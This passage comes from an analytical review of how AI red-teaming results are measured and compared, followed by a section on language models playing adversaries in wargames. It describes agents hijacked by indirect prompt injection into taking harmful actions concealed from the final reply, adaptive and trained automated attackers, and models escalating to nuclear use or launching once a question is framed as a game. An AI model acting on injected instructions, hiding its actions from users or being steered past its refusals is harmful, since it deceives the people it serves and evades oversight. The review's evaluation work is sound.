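CAISI found that trying the same attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Success rates differed widely between the attacker's goals, which the average doesn't show. Stealing a user's files had a low success rate but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email, so CAISI suggests looking at each goal separately.

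Attackers gain more from extra attempts if they can learn from their failures. Wallace and colleagues gave one attacker model a fixed number of queries to its target, which it used either as independent attempts or in sequence, seeing each result before trying again. The sequential attacks succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of queries. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that such an attacker's success rate on customer-management tasks rose from about 37% after one round to over 85% after three and close to 100% after ten. An evaluator who stopped after the first round would have missed most of the successful attacks.

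Even the wording of the attacker's instructions affects the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions differed widely in length, in how precisely they named the harm to look for, and in whether they defined it or gave examples. They then varied only the instructions, keeping the attacker model and its method the same. Starting from five sets of instructions that real organisations had used, they made 45 versions and ran 22,500 attacks against five target models.

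Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions included definitions of harm and 18.7% when they did not. Short and long instructions both led to higher success rates than medium ones. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because whether a version of the instructions had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five originals it came from, and the originals differed in other ways too.

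Feffer and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they controlled the type of harm, pairing every type with each of the five originals. Changing the type of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The main patterns also held when a leading commercial model, a stronger attacker overall, carried out the attacks. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate cannot be interpreted without the instructions that produced it. That conclusion may be too strong for a difference as large as CAISI's, but a difference of a few percentage points between two models could easily come from the instructions.

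### Success and the capability gap

If attackers differ this much, it would help to predict their success from something easier to measure. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried using general ability. They paired 22 attacker models with up to 29 targets, making more than 600 combinations, and had each attacker try to get its targets to answer 50 harmful requests. They made sure the attackers would not refuse the role, since refusals would have hidden differences in skill. For each pair, they recorded the best result from four attack methods, with up to 25 attempts per request.

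The study measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. Against any one target, success followed a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve as a function of the gap between the two models' scores. It was high when the attacker was more capable and dropped quickly once the target was ahead.

If *a* and *t* are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, Panfilov and colleagues define the gap as

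*g* = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*t*/(1 − *t*))

Their typical curve for the success rate *S* is then

ln(*S*/(1 − *S*)) = 1.73*g* − 0.79

When the scores are equal, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of 31%. Panfilov and colleagues forecast how human red-teamers will fare by treating a person as an attacker with a fixed score of 89.8%. The predicted success rate falls steadily as models pass that score, and the researchers conclude that people will become less effective at red-teaming.

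The forecast depends heavily on the assumed human score, which nobody measured. The formula gives these success rates for three possible values:

| Assumed human score | Against a target scoring 85% | Against a target scoring 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 3% |
| 89.8% | 49% | 11% |
| 95% | 79% | 31% |

Every row shows the same downward trend, but the levels differ. Against the weaker target, people succeed in a fifth of cases or almost four fifths, depending on their assumed exam performance.

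The assumed score is also far outside the range of the study's data, in which the best attacker scored about 62%. Panfilov and colleagues tested their method on new targets, and the curve for one family of models closely predicted success against leading commercial models. But all those targets scored higher than every attacker, so the test doesn't cover the part of the curve where the attacker outscores the target.

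An exam score may not even measure skill at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering. They suggest that persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge, though they note that a multiple-choice test does not measure persuasion directly. Two attackers with the same overall score could therefore differ greatly in how well they attack.

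Models can also differ as attackers for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models try to obtain answers to 70 harmful requests in conversations with the same nine targets. DeepSeek-R1 got answers with the most harmful grade from at least one target for 90% of the requests. The figure was 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often told the target what it was planning, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the harm it was supposed to cause. An evaluator who used only Qwen3 would have concluded that all nine targets were fairly safe.

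Training can also change an attacker's skill while the base model stays the same. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), training raised a small model's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had practised, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not capture such jumps, but point out that trained attackers often do poorly against newer targets. GPT-Red is a more serious exception to their framework. Wallace and colleagues built it by training GPT-5.5 to attack, and it did much better than GPT-5.5 on scenarios and goals that were not in its training.

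The targets' scores are an imperfect measure too. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out when fitting the forecast. Later Llama models followed the general trend. The likely explanation is unusually heavy safety training, which means the curve partly reflects how much effort developers put into safety. Newer models tend to be more capable and more carefully trained to refuse, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. If developers cut back on safety training, a more capable model might not be harder to attack.

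Finally, the forecast holds attackers' methods and tools fixed while the models improve. But people learn new methods, share them, and can use AI tools. Panfilov and colleagues found that better attack methods shifted the whole curve in the attacker's favour. The forecast is best read as a prediction about unaided people using the methods of 2025, for whom a decline is plausible.

### A public competition on thirteen models

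*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in late 2025 in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The agents ran on 13 leading models of differing capability. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

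Robustness was only weakly related to capability. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, more capable models were more robust. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that robustness did not correlate uniformly with capability.

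This weakens the case for predicting robustness from a test score, but it doesn't refute the capability-gap curve. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with a strong negative correlation or with none. All 13 models were also near the top of the field, whereas Panfilov and colleagues included very weak ones, and a trend that is obvious over a wide range can disappear within a narrow one. Hijacking an agent is also a different task from persuading a chatbot to answer a harmful request. The results do suggest that, among leading models, the developer's training affects robustness more than small differences in test scores do.

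After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks mostly carried over in one direction, from robust models to weaker ones:

| Attacks that had broken | Success against other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% against Claude Opus 4.5, 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% against more vulnerable models |

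A test suite built from attacks on weak models would make a robust model look almost invulnerable. Attacks that worked against the most robust model available make a better test, but they are scarce. Only 44 of the rerun attacks were first found against Claude Opus 4.5, and the people who found them may have been unusually skilled. Participants could also adapt a method that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks seem to transfer between models more than if people had developed them separately.

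The one-way pattern does not always hold. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models and found that its attacks on one often failed on the others, because it had learned to exploit each model's particular weaknesses. Similarly, the Go adversary that beat KataGo in almost every game rarely beat other strong programs. Attacks seem to carry over best when they exploit a weakness that many systems share, and an attacker with unlimited practice on one target does not need to find one.

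The competition's rates may not predict how often real attacks would succeed. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and few real attackers would have that information. A few skilled participants also had a large influence on the results, and effort varied between models and scenarios. The ranking of models is more reliable than the rates, because participants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the order changed little as the competition went on.

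Because participants had generous access, Dziemian and colleagues describe the success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack. That is reasonable for attackers no more skilled than the participants, but the bound can't hold for all attackers, because OpenAI later ran GPT-Red on a copy of the same scenarios and got much higher success rates.

### People and automated attackers

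Studies that compare people with automated attackers disagree about which are better. Three of them produced these results:

| Study | People | Automation | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public challenges, 2024–2025 | 47.6% | 69.5% | Challenges that each user eventually solved |
| Tests of published defences, 2025 | 100% | 69% | Cases that the whole group, or one search method, broke |
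| GPT-Red, 2026 | 13% | 84% | Success on the competition's scenarios |

The first row comes from *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public site where people practise attacking AI systems. Each case is one user working on one challenge. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved more of their challenges.

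The number of attempts probably explains much of the difference. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8, so automation used about 59 times as many attempts per session to achieve about one and a half times the success rate. People working by hand may well have been more effective per attempt. Successful manual sessions also tended to be faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones.

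Mulla and colleagues also used the number of attempts to decide which sessions were automated. Their first set of rules labelled sessions of more than 1,000 attempts as automated and those of 10 or fewer as manual. The number of attempts was also the strongest signal in the program that helped sort the rest. A casual visitor who tried five times and left would normally count as a manual failure. Many visitors were like this, since the median user made only 18 attempts in total.

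Users also chose their own methods. People who write a program to attack a challenge are probably more skilled or determined than average, which would make automation look more effective than it is. But Mulla and colleagues point out that nobody bothers to automate a challenge they can solve in five minutes, so automation is used mostly on the harder challenges, which would make it look less effective. The data don't show which effect is larger.

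In 187 of the 347 cases in the "automated" group, the user combined automated and manual sessions. These mixed cases had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. Human involvement didn't necessarily lower the success rate, because users may have switched methods when the first one failed.

The second row, where people did better, comes from Nasr and colleagues. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and people succeeded in 100%. But the human figure is the collective result of a competition with more than 500 participants, where a case counted as a success if any of them succeeded.

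Counting only a group's best result can reverse a comparison between people and an automated search. Suppose that each of 500 people independently has a 1% chance of breaking a defence, while the search has a 69% chance. The chance that at least one person succeeds is over 99%. Real participants share ideas and make similar mistakes, so their attempts aren't independent and the group's advantage is smaller. The group's result is still the right measure for a worst-case claim about a system that many people will attack, since one success may be enough, but it doesn't show how well a typical attacker will do.

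Automated attackers can benefit from the same rule. Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97% because, for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of their four attackers got a fully harmful answer from at least one of the nine targets. Claude 4 Sonnet gave such answers to 3% of the requests. The 97% therefore describes the whole collection of models and does not measure the risk from any one of them.

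Newer models have made automated red-teaming much stronger. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026), the model succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from the 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without access to the target. Letting the same model try attacks on the target first was enough to put it ahead of people.

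OpenAI's 13% for people is probably an average over individual human attacks, not the share of scenarios that the competition's participants broke as a group. Dziemian and colleagues report that even the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and every other model failed in a larger share. OpenAI's copy of the competition may also have differed from the original. If the 13% is an average, OpenAI's comparison is between typical human attacks and the attacks that GPT-Red chose to submit after practising on the target. GPT-Red would probably still be ahead on equal terms, but by a smaller margin than 84% to 13%.

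Training the attacker seems to matter most on difficult targets. On ten tasks in which the attacker had to make a coding agent leak data, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled after that while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. An evaluator who compared the two only on easy tasks would have had little reason to prefer the trained attacker.

Wallace and colleagues caution that their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce. The comparison couldn't test this, because the organisers had fixed each scenario, the attacker's goal and where the attack would appear, all of which real attackers choose for themselves.

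Automated attacks also have the advantage of speed. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models solved up to 61% of 70 challenges and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on difficult ones. A real attacker with little time or money might therefore prefer an automated method even if it succeeded less often than an expert. A forecast of real attacks has to account for the time and money each method takes, as well as its success rate.

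### When success rates can be compared

Most of these disagreements arise because "attack success rate" refers to different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison fair only if the goals, access, budget and rule for combining attempts match. The measurements must also be accurate, which requires test requests that represent those goals and a judge that detects success equally well in every system.

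In the 2025 competition, the counting rule greatly affects the success rate. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. But they could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634, so the success rate per submission is 12.8%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate is 0.5% per attempt but 35% if a scenario counts as broken after one success. All these figures are correct, but comparing one of them with a figure calculated differently in another study would be meaningless.

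Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in published research. One study had reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established one. The study collected 392 responses to each request with its own method and used another model to pick the most promising for judging, but it judged only a single response from the established method. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time. The two figures therefore can't show which method is better.

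They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 specialised attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the apparent effectiveness of some attack methods comes from the number of attempts.

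How successes are counted also affects which parts of an attacker matter. Panfilov and colleagues gave their attackers an assistant model that graded each attempt. A better assistant raised success when only the top-graded attempt counted, because it chose better attempts, but it made almost no difference when any of 25 attempts could count.

Using the same requests for every system does not help if the requests are poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from one published set that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answered all ten would look very unsafe on this test, even though only one of its answers would clearly break the rules.

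Judges can create differences between systems that are equally safe. Suppose that a share *α* of a system's responses are truly harmful. If the judge correctly flags a share *h* of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the measured success rate will on average be

*hα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from both. Yet the measured rates are 46% for system A and 60% for system B, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. The error rates that produce these figures are:

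| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |

Running more attacks would not remove this difference, because it doesn't come from chance. Such differences can easily arise. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one Claude model's safe responses as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

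If evaluators know the judge's error rates for each system, they can correct the result by subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing by *h* − *f*. This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%, for system B and the same figure for system A. To estimate those rates, people have to check a sample of responses from each system, and a single overall accuracy figure for the judge is not enough.

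## Wargames with language models as players

Prize competitions let real people attack the AI system under test. The opponent in a wargame is usually a foreign government in a crisis that has not happened, so an officer, a student or, increasingly, a language model plays its part. Nobody can check these players directly against the opponent they represent.

### The missing opponent

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) defines a wargame as a simulation of conflict in which the participants' decisions influence later events. Typically, players read about an imagined crisis and decide what their side will do. An *adjudicator*, either a person or a program, then rules on the consequences, and the next turn begins.

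Foreign leaders don't take part in their rivals' wargames, and records of how they made decisions in past crises are often secret. The known crises are few, and they involved different leaders and weapons. League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody has fought a nuclear war, so there is no data on decisions near the top of the escalation ladder, the series of steps from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear attack. Evaluators therefore can't measure how closely a language model emulates the intended opponent. Small errors in single moves can also compound over a game.

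The organisers also decide what the emulator may do, which can determine the result. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise that cost about $250 million and combined live forces with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then launched a surprise attack with missiles and small boats that sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships in the simulation.

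The organisers refloated the fleet and continued. They told the opposing force to put its air defences in the open, where the American side could destroy them, and forbade it to fire on an airborne landing. Van Riper stepped down as commander in protest, and the American side won. The final report from US Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, acknowledged that these restrictions had in effect scripted the outcome.

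Refloating the fleet made practical sense because thousands of troops were waiting to take part and the exercise had other things to test. The first attack still revealed a serious weakness if the simulation treated the boats and missiles realistically. The later victory showed only how the American plan worked against an opponent barred from some of its best moves, so it was poor evidence for either a worst-case or an expected-outcome claim.

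Human red teams also bring their own assumptions. One common error is *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. This error may have affected a game about Taiwan that George Mason University held in December 2023, which Jaffer and Jones (2024) describe in *Artificial Instinct*. Two versions of a US government committee faced the same crisis. Nine people played the roles in one, and GPT-4 played all nine in the other. University staff played China against each committee separately.

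The human committee threatened force, approved offensive cyber operations and sent the navy to escort merchant ships. GPT-4 relied more on diplomacy and defensive measures. After three turns, China backed down in the committee's game, but in GPT-4's game it seized two small Taiwanese islands and prepared to invade Taiwan.

The wargame does not establish that GPT-4's caution invited an attack. Americans made China's decisions, and they may have assumed that Chinese leaders would respond to threats and restraint as Americans expect. A real Chinese government might have treated the naval escorts as a provocation. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge this possible mirror-imaging and add that the China team was not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. Each committee also played only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

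An AI-played opponent should therefore be compared with human red teams as they are, including their restrictions and biases.

### How closely models match human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with three OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The experts formed 48 teams, which played advisers to the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Over two moves, the teams could choose from 21 actions, including diplomacy, cyber attacks and military strikes. Each model then simulated teams of six playing the same game, with 80 games per set-up.

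GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the difference was not statistically significant, which is a weak test with only 48 human teams. The count also treats every action as equally important. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels, although it matched the human teams on the most actions.

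Lamparth and colleagues told the models that everyone on a team was a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant change in the actions chosen. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to emulate a particular foreign leader by describing that leader's character, though newer models may follow such descriptions better. The simulated players seldom disagreed, even when instructed to debate, and longer discussions generally led to more aggressive choices.

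Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six newer models on four simulations that instructors had designed for students at American universities. Three concerned international tensions, in the Arctic, the Middle East and around Taiwan, and the fourth concerned a wildfire in the United States. Each student group played one government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models received the same reading material and options. The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students:

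| Model | Round one (63 choices) | Round two (45 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each choice had three to six options, so a program that picked at random would agree with the students 17% to 33% of the time. Four of the six models did clearly better than that in round one, but in round two all six did about as well as random choice.

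Solopova and colleagues conclude that models diverge from people as a crisis develops, but part of the drop in agreement may occur because the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement, lasted only one round. Its 18 choices raise the round-one figures and are missing from round two. In the extreme case, if Gemini matched the students on all 18, its round-one agreement on the other simulations would have been only 36%, close to its 33% in round two.

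The study also does not report how often two groups of students would agree with each other. Without that figure, 54% could mean that Gemini is a mediocre imitation of students or that it matches them nearly as well as another group of students would.

Even perfect agreement between models and human players would be weak evidence about a foreign adversary. The students who played Russia and China were emulators too, and a model that copied them exactly would also copy any mirror-imaging. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, nobody played China. The researchers assigned it either an escalating or a steady posture, and a team's first move did not affect the situation it faced in the second. The comparison therefore covers how American advisers respond to a briefing, which is useful for emulating American advisers, but not how Chinese leaders would adapt to them.

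Disagreement with students doesn't prove that a model emulates a foreign government badly either, since the students may be wrong. But two results are worrying. Agreement was lowest in the Arctic simulation, which involved more rivalry than the wildfire. All six models also justified their choices mostly by appealing to stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. It would be odd for every government in a confrontation to think this way, though a relief agency might.

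### An AI-played Russia

George Mason University tested an AI adversary more directly in November 2025. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the exercise, in which "ChatGPT 4.0" played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Over five turns, the participants tried to agree on a NATO response, and the model chose Russia's actions. A gamemaster checked the model's output only for obvious errors.

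The organisers defined Russia's goals for the model in their prompt, which listed Russian priorities and gave weights to several state institutions, with the greatest weight on Vladimir Putin's regime. The prompt also penalised escalation, using an average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested at the United Nations and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The response split the attachés, some of whom wanted to keep pressing while others feared losing the public argument.

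The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged the model's play coherent and recognisably Russian in its use of ambiguity and deniable pressure. But they found it too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate step, and it showed little of the brinkmanship that the specialists associate with the Kremlin. Its operations also ran without the delays, corruption and poor communication that hamper real Russian ones.

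Wolfe gives two likely reasons for the restraint. The prompt rewarded caution, and language models tend to produce measured, consensus-style answers because of the text they learn from. One game with one prompt can't separate these explanations. An evaluator who took the game as evidence that Russia would avoid open conflict would partly be repeating an assumption from the prompt.

The model also adapted poorly. Participants noticed that it increased pressure step by step, whatever NATO did. The prompt allowed for some changes, such as adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO used force, but they were too small to affect the model's behaviour noticeably. An opponent that kept escalating at the same pace could not have fairly tested a NATO plan that depended on deterring Russia.

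The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy, and cited a maritime safety treaty to justify a kind of exclusion zone that the treaty doesn't provide for. Human role-players make mistakes too, and the exercise had no human-played Russia for comparison, so it can't show whether a human or the model would have been more realistic.

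Expert approval is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a model trained on published writing about Russia may satisfy specialists by repeating ideas they already hold, including wrong ones. Wolfe acknowledges that such behaviour is inherently difficult to validate.

The exercise was better at exposing problems on the NATO side. When the model invented a legal justification for Russia's presence, the attachés had to work out how to rebut it in public, and their debate showed where allied interests diverged. Planners can learn from that problem whether or not Russia would have made the argument, as long as it could have.

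### Why some models escalate and others hold back

Other studies have found much less restraint. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in simulated international crises. All five escalated in some way. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the simulation had eight AI-controlled nations and that the models escalated even when the starting situation was neutral.

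In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. According to Payne's summary, the players could announce one intention and then act differently, and they remembered earlier moves that had shocked them. League and Dawson report that tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of Payne's games.

League and Dawson expected something similar when they ran their own game, in which AI players controlled Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The states carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they still avoided it after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the crisis turned nuclear.

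The games differ in several ways at once:

| Game | Goal of the AI player | How it chose moves | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan game, 2023 | Advise the US government | Open recommendations and a list | Mostly defensive play |
| Arctic exercise, 2025 | Weighted Russian priorities, with a penalty for escalation | Open | Steady pressure short of open conflict |
| Payne | Set by the game | From a list | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
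| League and Dawson, first two versions | Chosen by the players | Open | No war |
| League and Dawson, third version | Red told to settle the dispute on its terms | Open | Nuclear use |

The goal is the best-supported explanation, because League and Dawson changed it within a single game. An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues also supports this explanation. They ran their game with and without the president's three priorities, in order: protect American troops, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. Adding the priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to choose certain options for holding fire, even though the priorities included avoiding escalation.

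Some games favor victory over peace in their rules and prompts. In the strategy game behind *Age of LLM* (2026), a win earns three points and a draw earns one. The prompt opens by naming nuclear and military victory, and it presents peace only as a way to force a draw. The paper acknowledges that this wording plausibly contributed to the lopsided results.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and a launch wins outright. The model makes only the final move, so nobody can retaliate, and launching is a best response. A model that launches may be following the rules of the game, and might advise a real government differently. Several models refused when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

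The evidence from League and Dawson is still thin. They ran each version only a few times. Suppose they had played three games with the goal and three without, and nuclear weapons had appeared in every game with the goal and in none without it. If three of the six games would have turned nuclear regardless of the goal, chance alone would produce a split that complete, in either direction, one time in ten. Red may also have kept the extra weapons from the second version, in which case the goal might have mattered only in combination with them.

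The players in League and Dawson's third version used nuclear weapons without a list of actions, so a list is not necessary for nuclear use. The Taiwan game suggests that a list isn't sufficient either, because GPT-4 stayed mostly defensive even though the game's questionnaires included tactical and strategic nuclear strikes as options. That evidence is weak, since GPT-4 often left the questionnaires incomplete. A list might still make nuclear use more frequent by presenting strikes to a player who would not have thought of them.

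The choice of model affects how much escalation occurs. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that the most escalatory and unpredictable of the five models tested by Rivera and colleagues was the only one not trained on human feedback. Solopova and colleagues found that all six of their models chose more severe actions in the second round, with the largest increase for Mistral and the smallest for Qwen. The students escalated too, so some of the increase probably came from the scenarios.

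Panda and Reddie (2026), writing in War on the Rocks, blame the training text, which they say contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of the Rivera and Lamparth studies, also suspects the training text, but The Decoder reports that she told Politico the cause is not really known. A bias from training could explain a general tendency to escalate, but not by itself why changing the goal turned a peaceful game into a nuclear one. The goal might, however, bring out a tendency that is otherwise hidden.

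Adjudication is harder to assess. If an adjudicator often rules that limited strikes succeed, players will learn that striking works. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes using adjudication practices from traditional wargaming to improve how AI judges grade. Having several adjudicators rule on the same moves would show where they disagree, but not how a biased one would change a whole game, because players react to each ruling. Adjudication can't explain every difference between models and people, because some appeared in the study by Lamparth and colleagues, where the second move didn't depend on a ruling about the first.

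The opponent may also affect how far models escalate. The models played against people in both George Mason games and against other AI players in the studies by Rivera, Payne, and League and Dawson. Two models that each expect the other to attack could keep escalating in response to each other when a cautious person would have stopped. The first two versions of League and Dawson's game show that AI players don't always do this, but the effect could still contribute to the high rates elsewhere.

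New studies won't settle the question if they change several things at once. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on the design by Rivera and colleagues but changes the descriptions of the nations, the scenarios, the available actions and the models, so if its results differed from theirs, nobody could tell which change was responsible. League and Dawson propose a few hundred games with a single version of one model and one scenario, varying only whether the game sets the goal and whether players choose from a list. Adding human opponents to some of those games would test another explanation but would cost more.

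Early computer wargames are a reason not to equate rationality with restraint. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early American efforts to replace human players with computer models. The change made play more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use. The specialists in the Arctic exercise, by contrast, thought the model too rational because it was so cautious. In both cases, what looked rational depended on the goals and penalties people had built into the game.

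### The case for AI players

Human wargames are expensive and slow, which limits how often they can be repeated. League and Dawson estimate that AI players could complete hundreds of games in hours, while people complete dozens over months. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), a simulated exercise about an AI incident took less than a minute, while a small group of people might need twenty minutes or more. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that cheaper games would let more people join foreign policy debates and would widen the range of ideas.

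Organisers can also run controlled experiments by replaying the same crisis with one change, which they can't do with people who remember the first game. AI players can suggest options that people overlook. In the Taiwan game, GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, and the human committee said afterwards that it would probably have considered such ideas and often adopted them.

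More games give a more precise estimate of how a model plays, but they don't make it a better emulator. If a model used nuclear weapons in 95% of 1,000 independent games, the margin of error would be only about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% figure would describe the model in that game, and it could be far from the chance that a real leader would do the same. League and Dawson saw an extreme case of habitual play in some Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation on the board.

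Using several models adds some variety, but the models may share habits from similar training, so six models do not amount to six independent opinions about a foreign government. Solopova and colleagues found that agreement was very slightly higher among their six models alone than when the students' choices were included.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever replace expert players in games built around argument and judgement. People bring grudges, loyalties and faulty memories to a wargame, and Cohen argues that these help it resemble real decision-making. The discussions that Lamparth and colleagues simulated were artificially harmonious, which supports this concern. But American players have different grudges and loyalties from a foreign leadership, so human quirks don't guarantee fidelity either.

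Using AI players is easier to justify when the goal is to find ways a plan could fail. A thousand AI-played games may produce some possible adversary moves that a human team would miss, and people can then check whether each move is physically and politically possible. Predicting what the adversary will probably do requires realistic move frequencies, which none of these studies can supply. Defense One (2025) makes a related distinction, describing AI as relatively sound for familiar topics, where people can cross-check the results, and riskier for unfamiliar ones.

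The US military is also trying AI opponents that are not language models. Its "Mindgame" tournament pits service members, government civilians and contractors against an AI adversary in simulated battles involving drone swarms and aircraft carriers. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that the company Strategy Robot built the adversary using computational game theory, and that a language model helps players review their games afterwards. The tournament was due to begin on 1 December 2026 and end on 1 April 2027, so there are no final results yet. The results will measure how well the participants do against a strong and adaptive player, but a foreign commander might be weaker, or use methods that the simulation doesn't include.

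### The demand for a safety case

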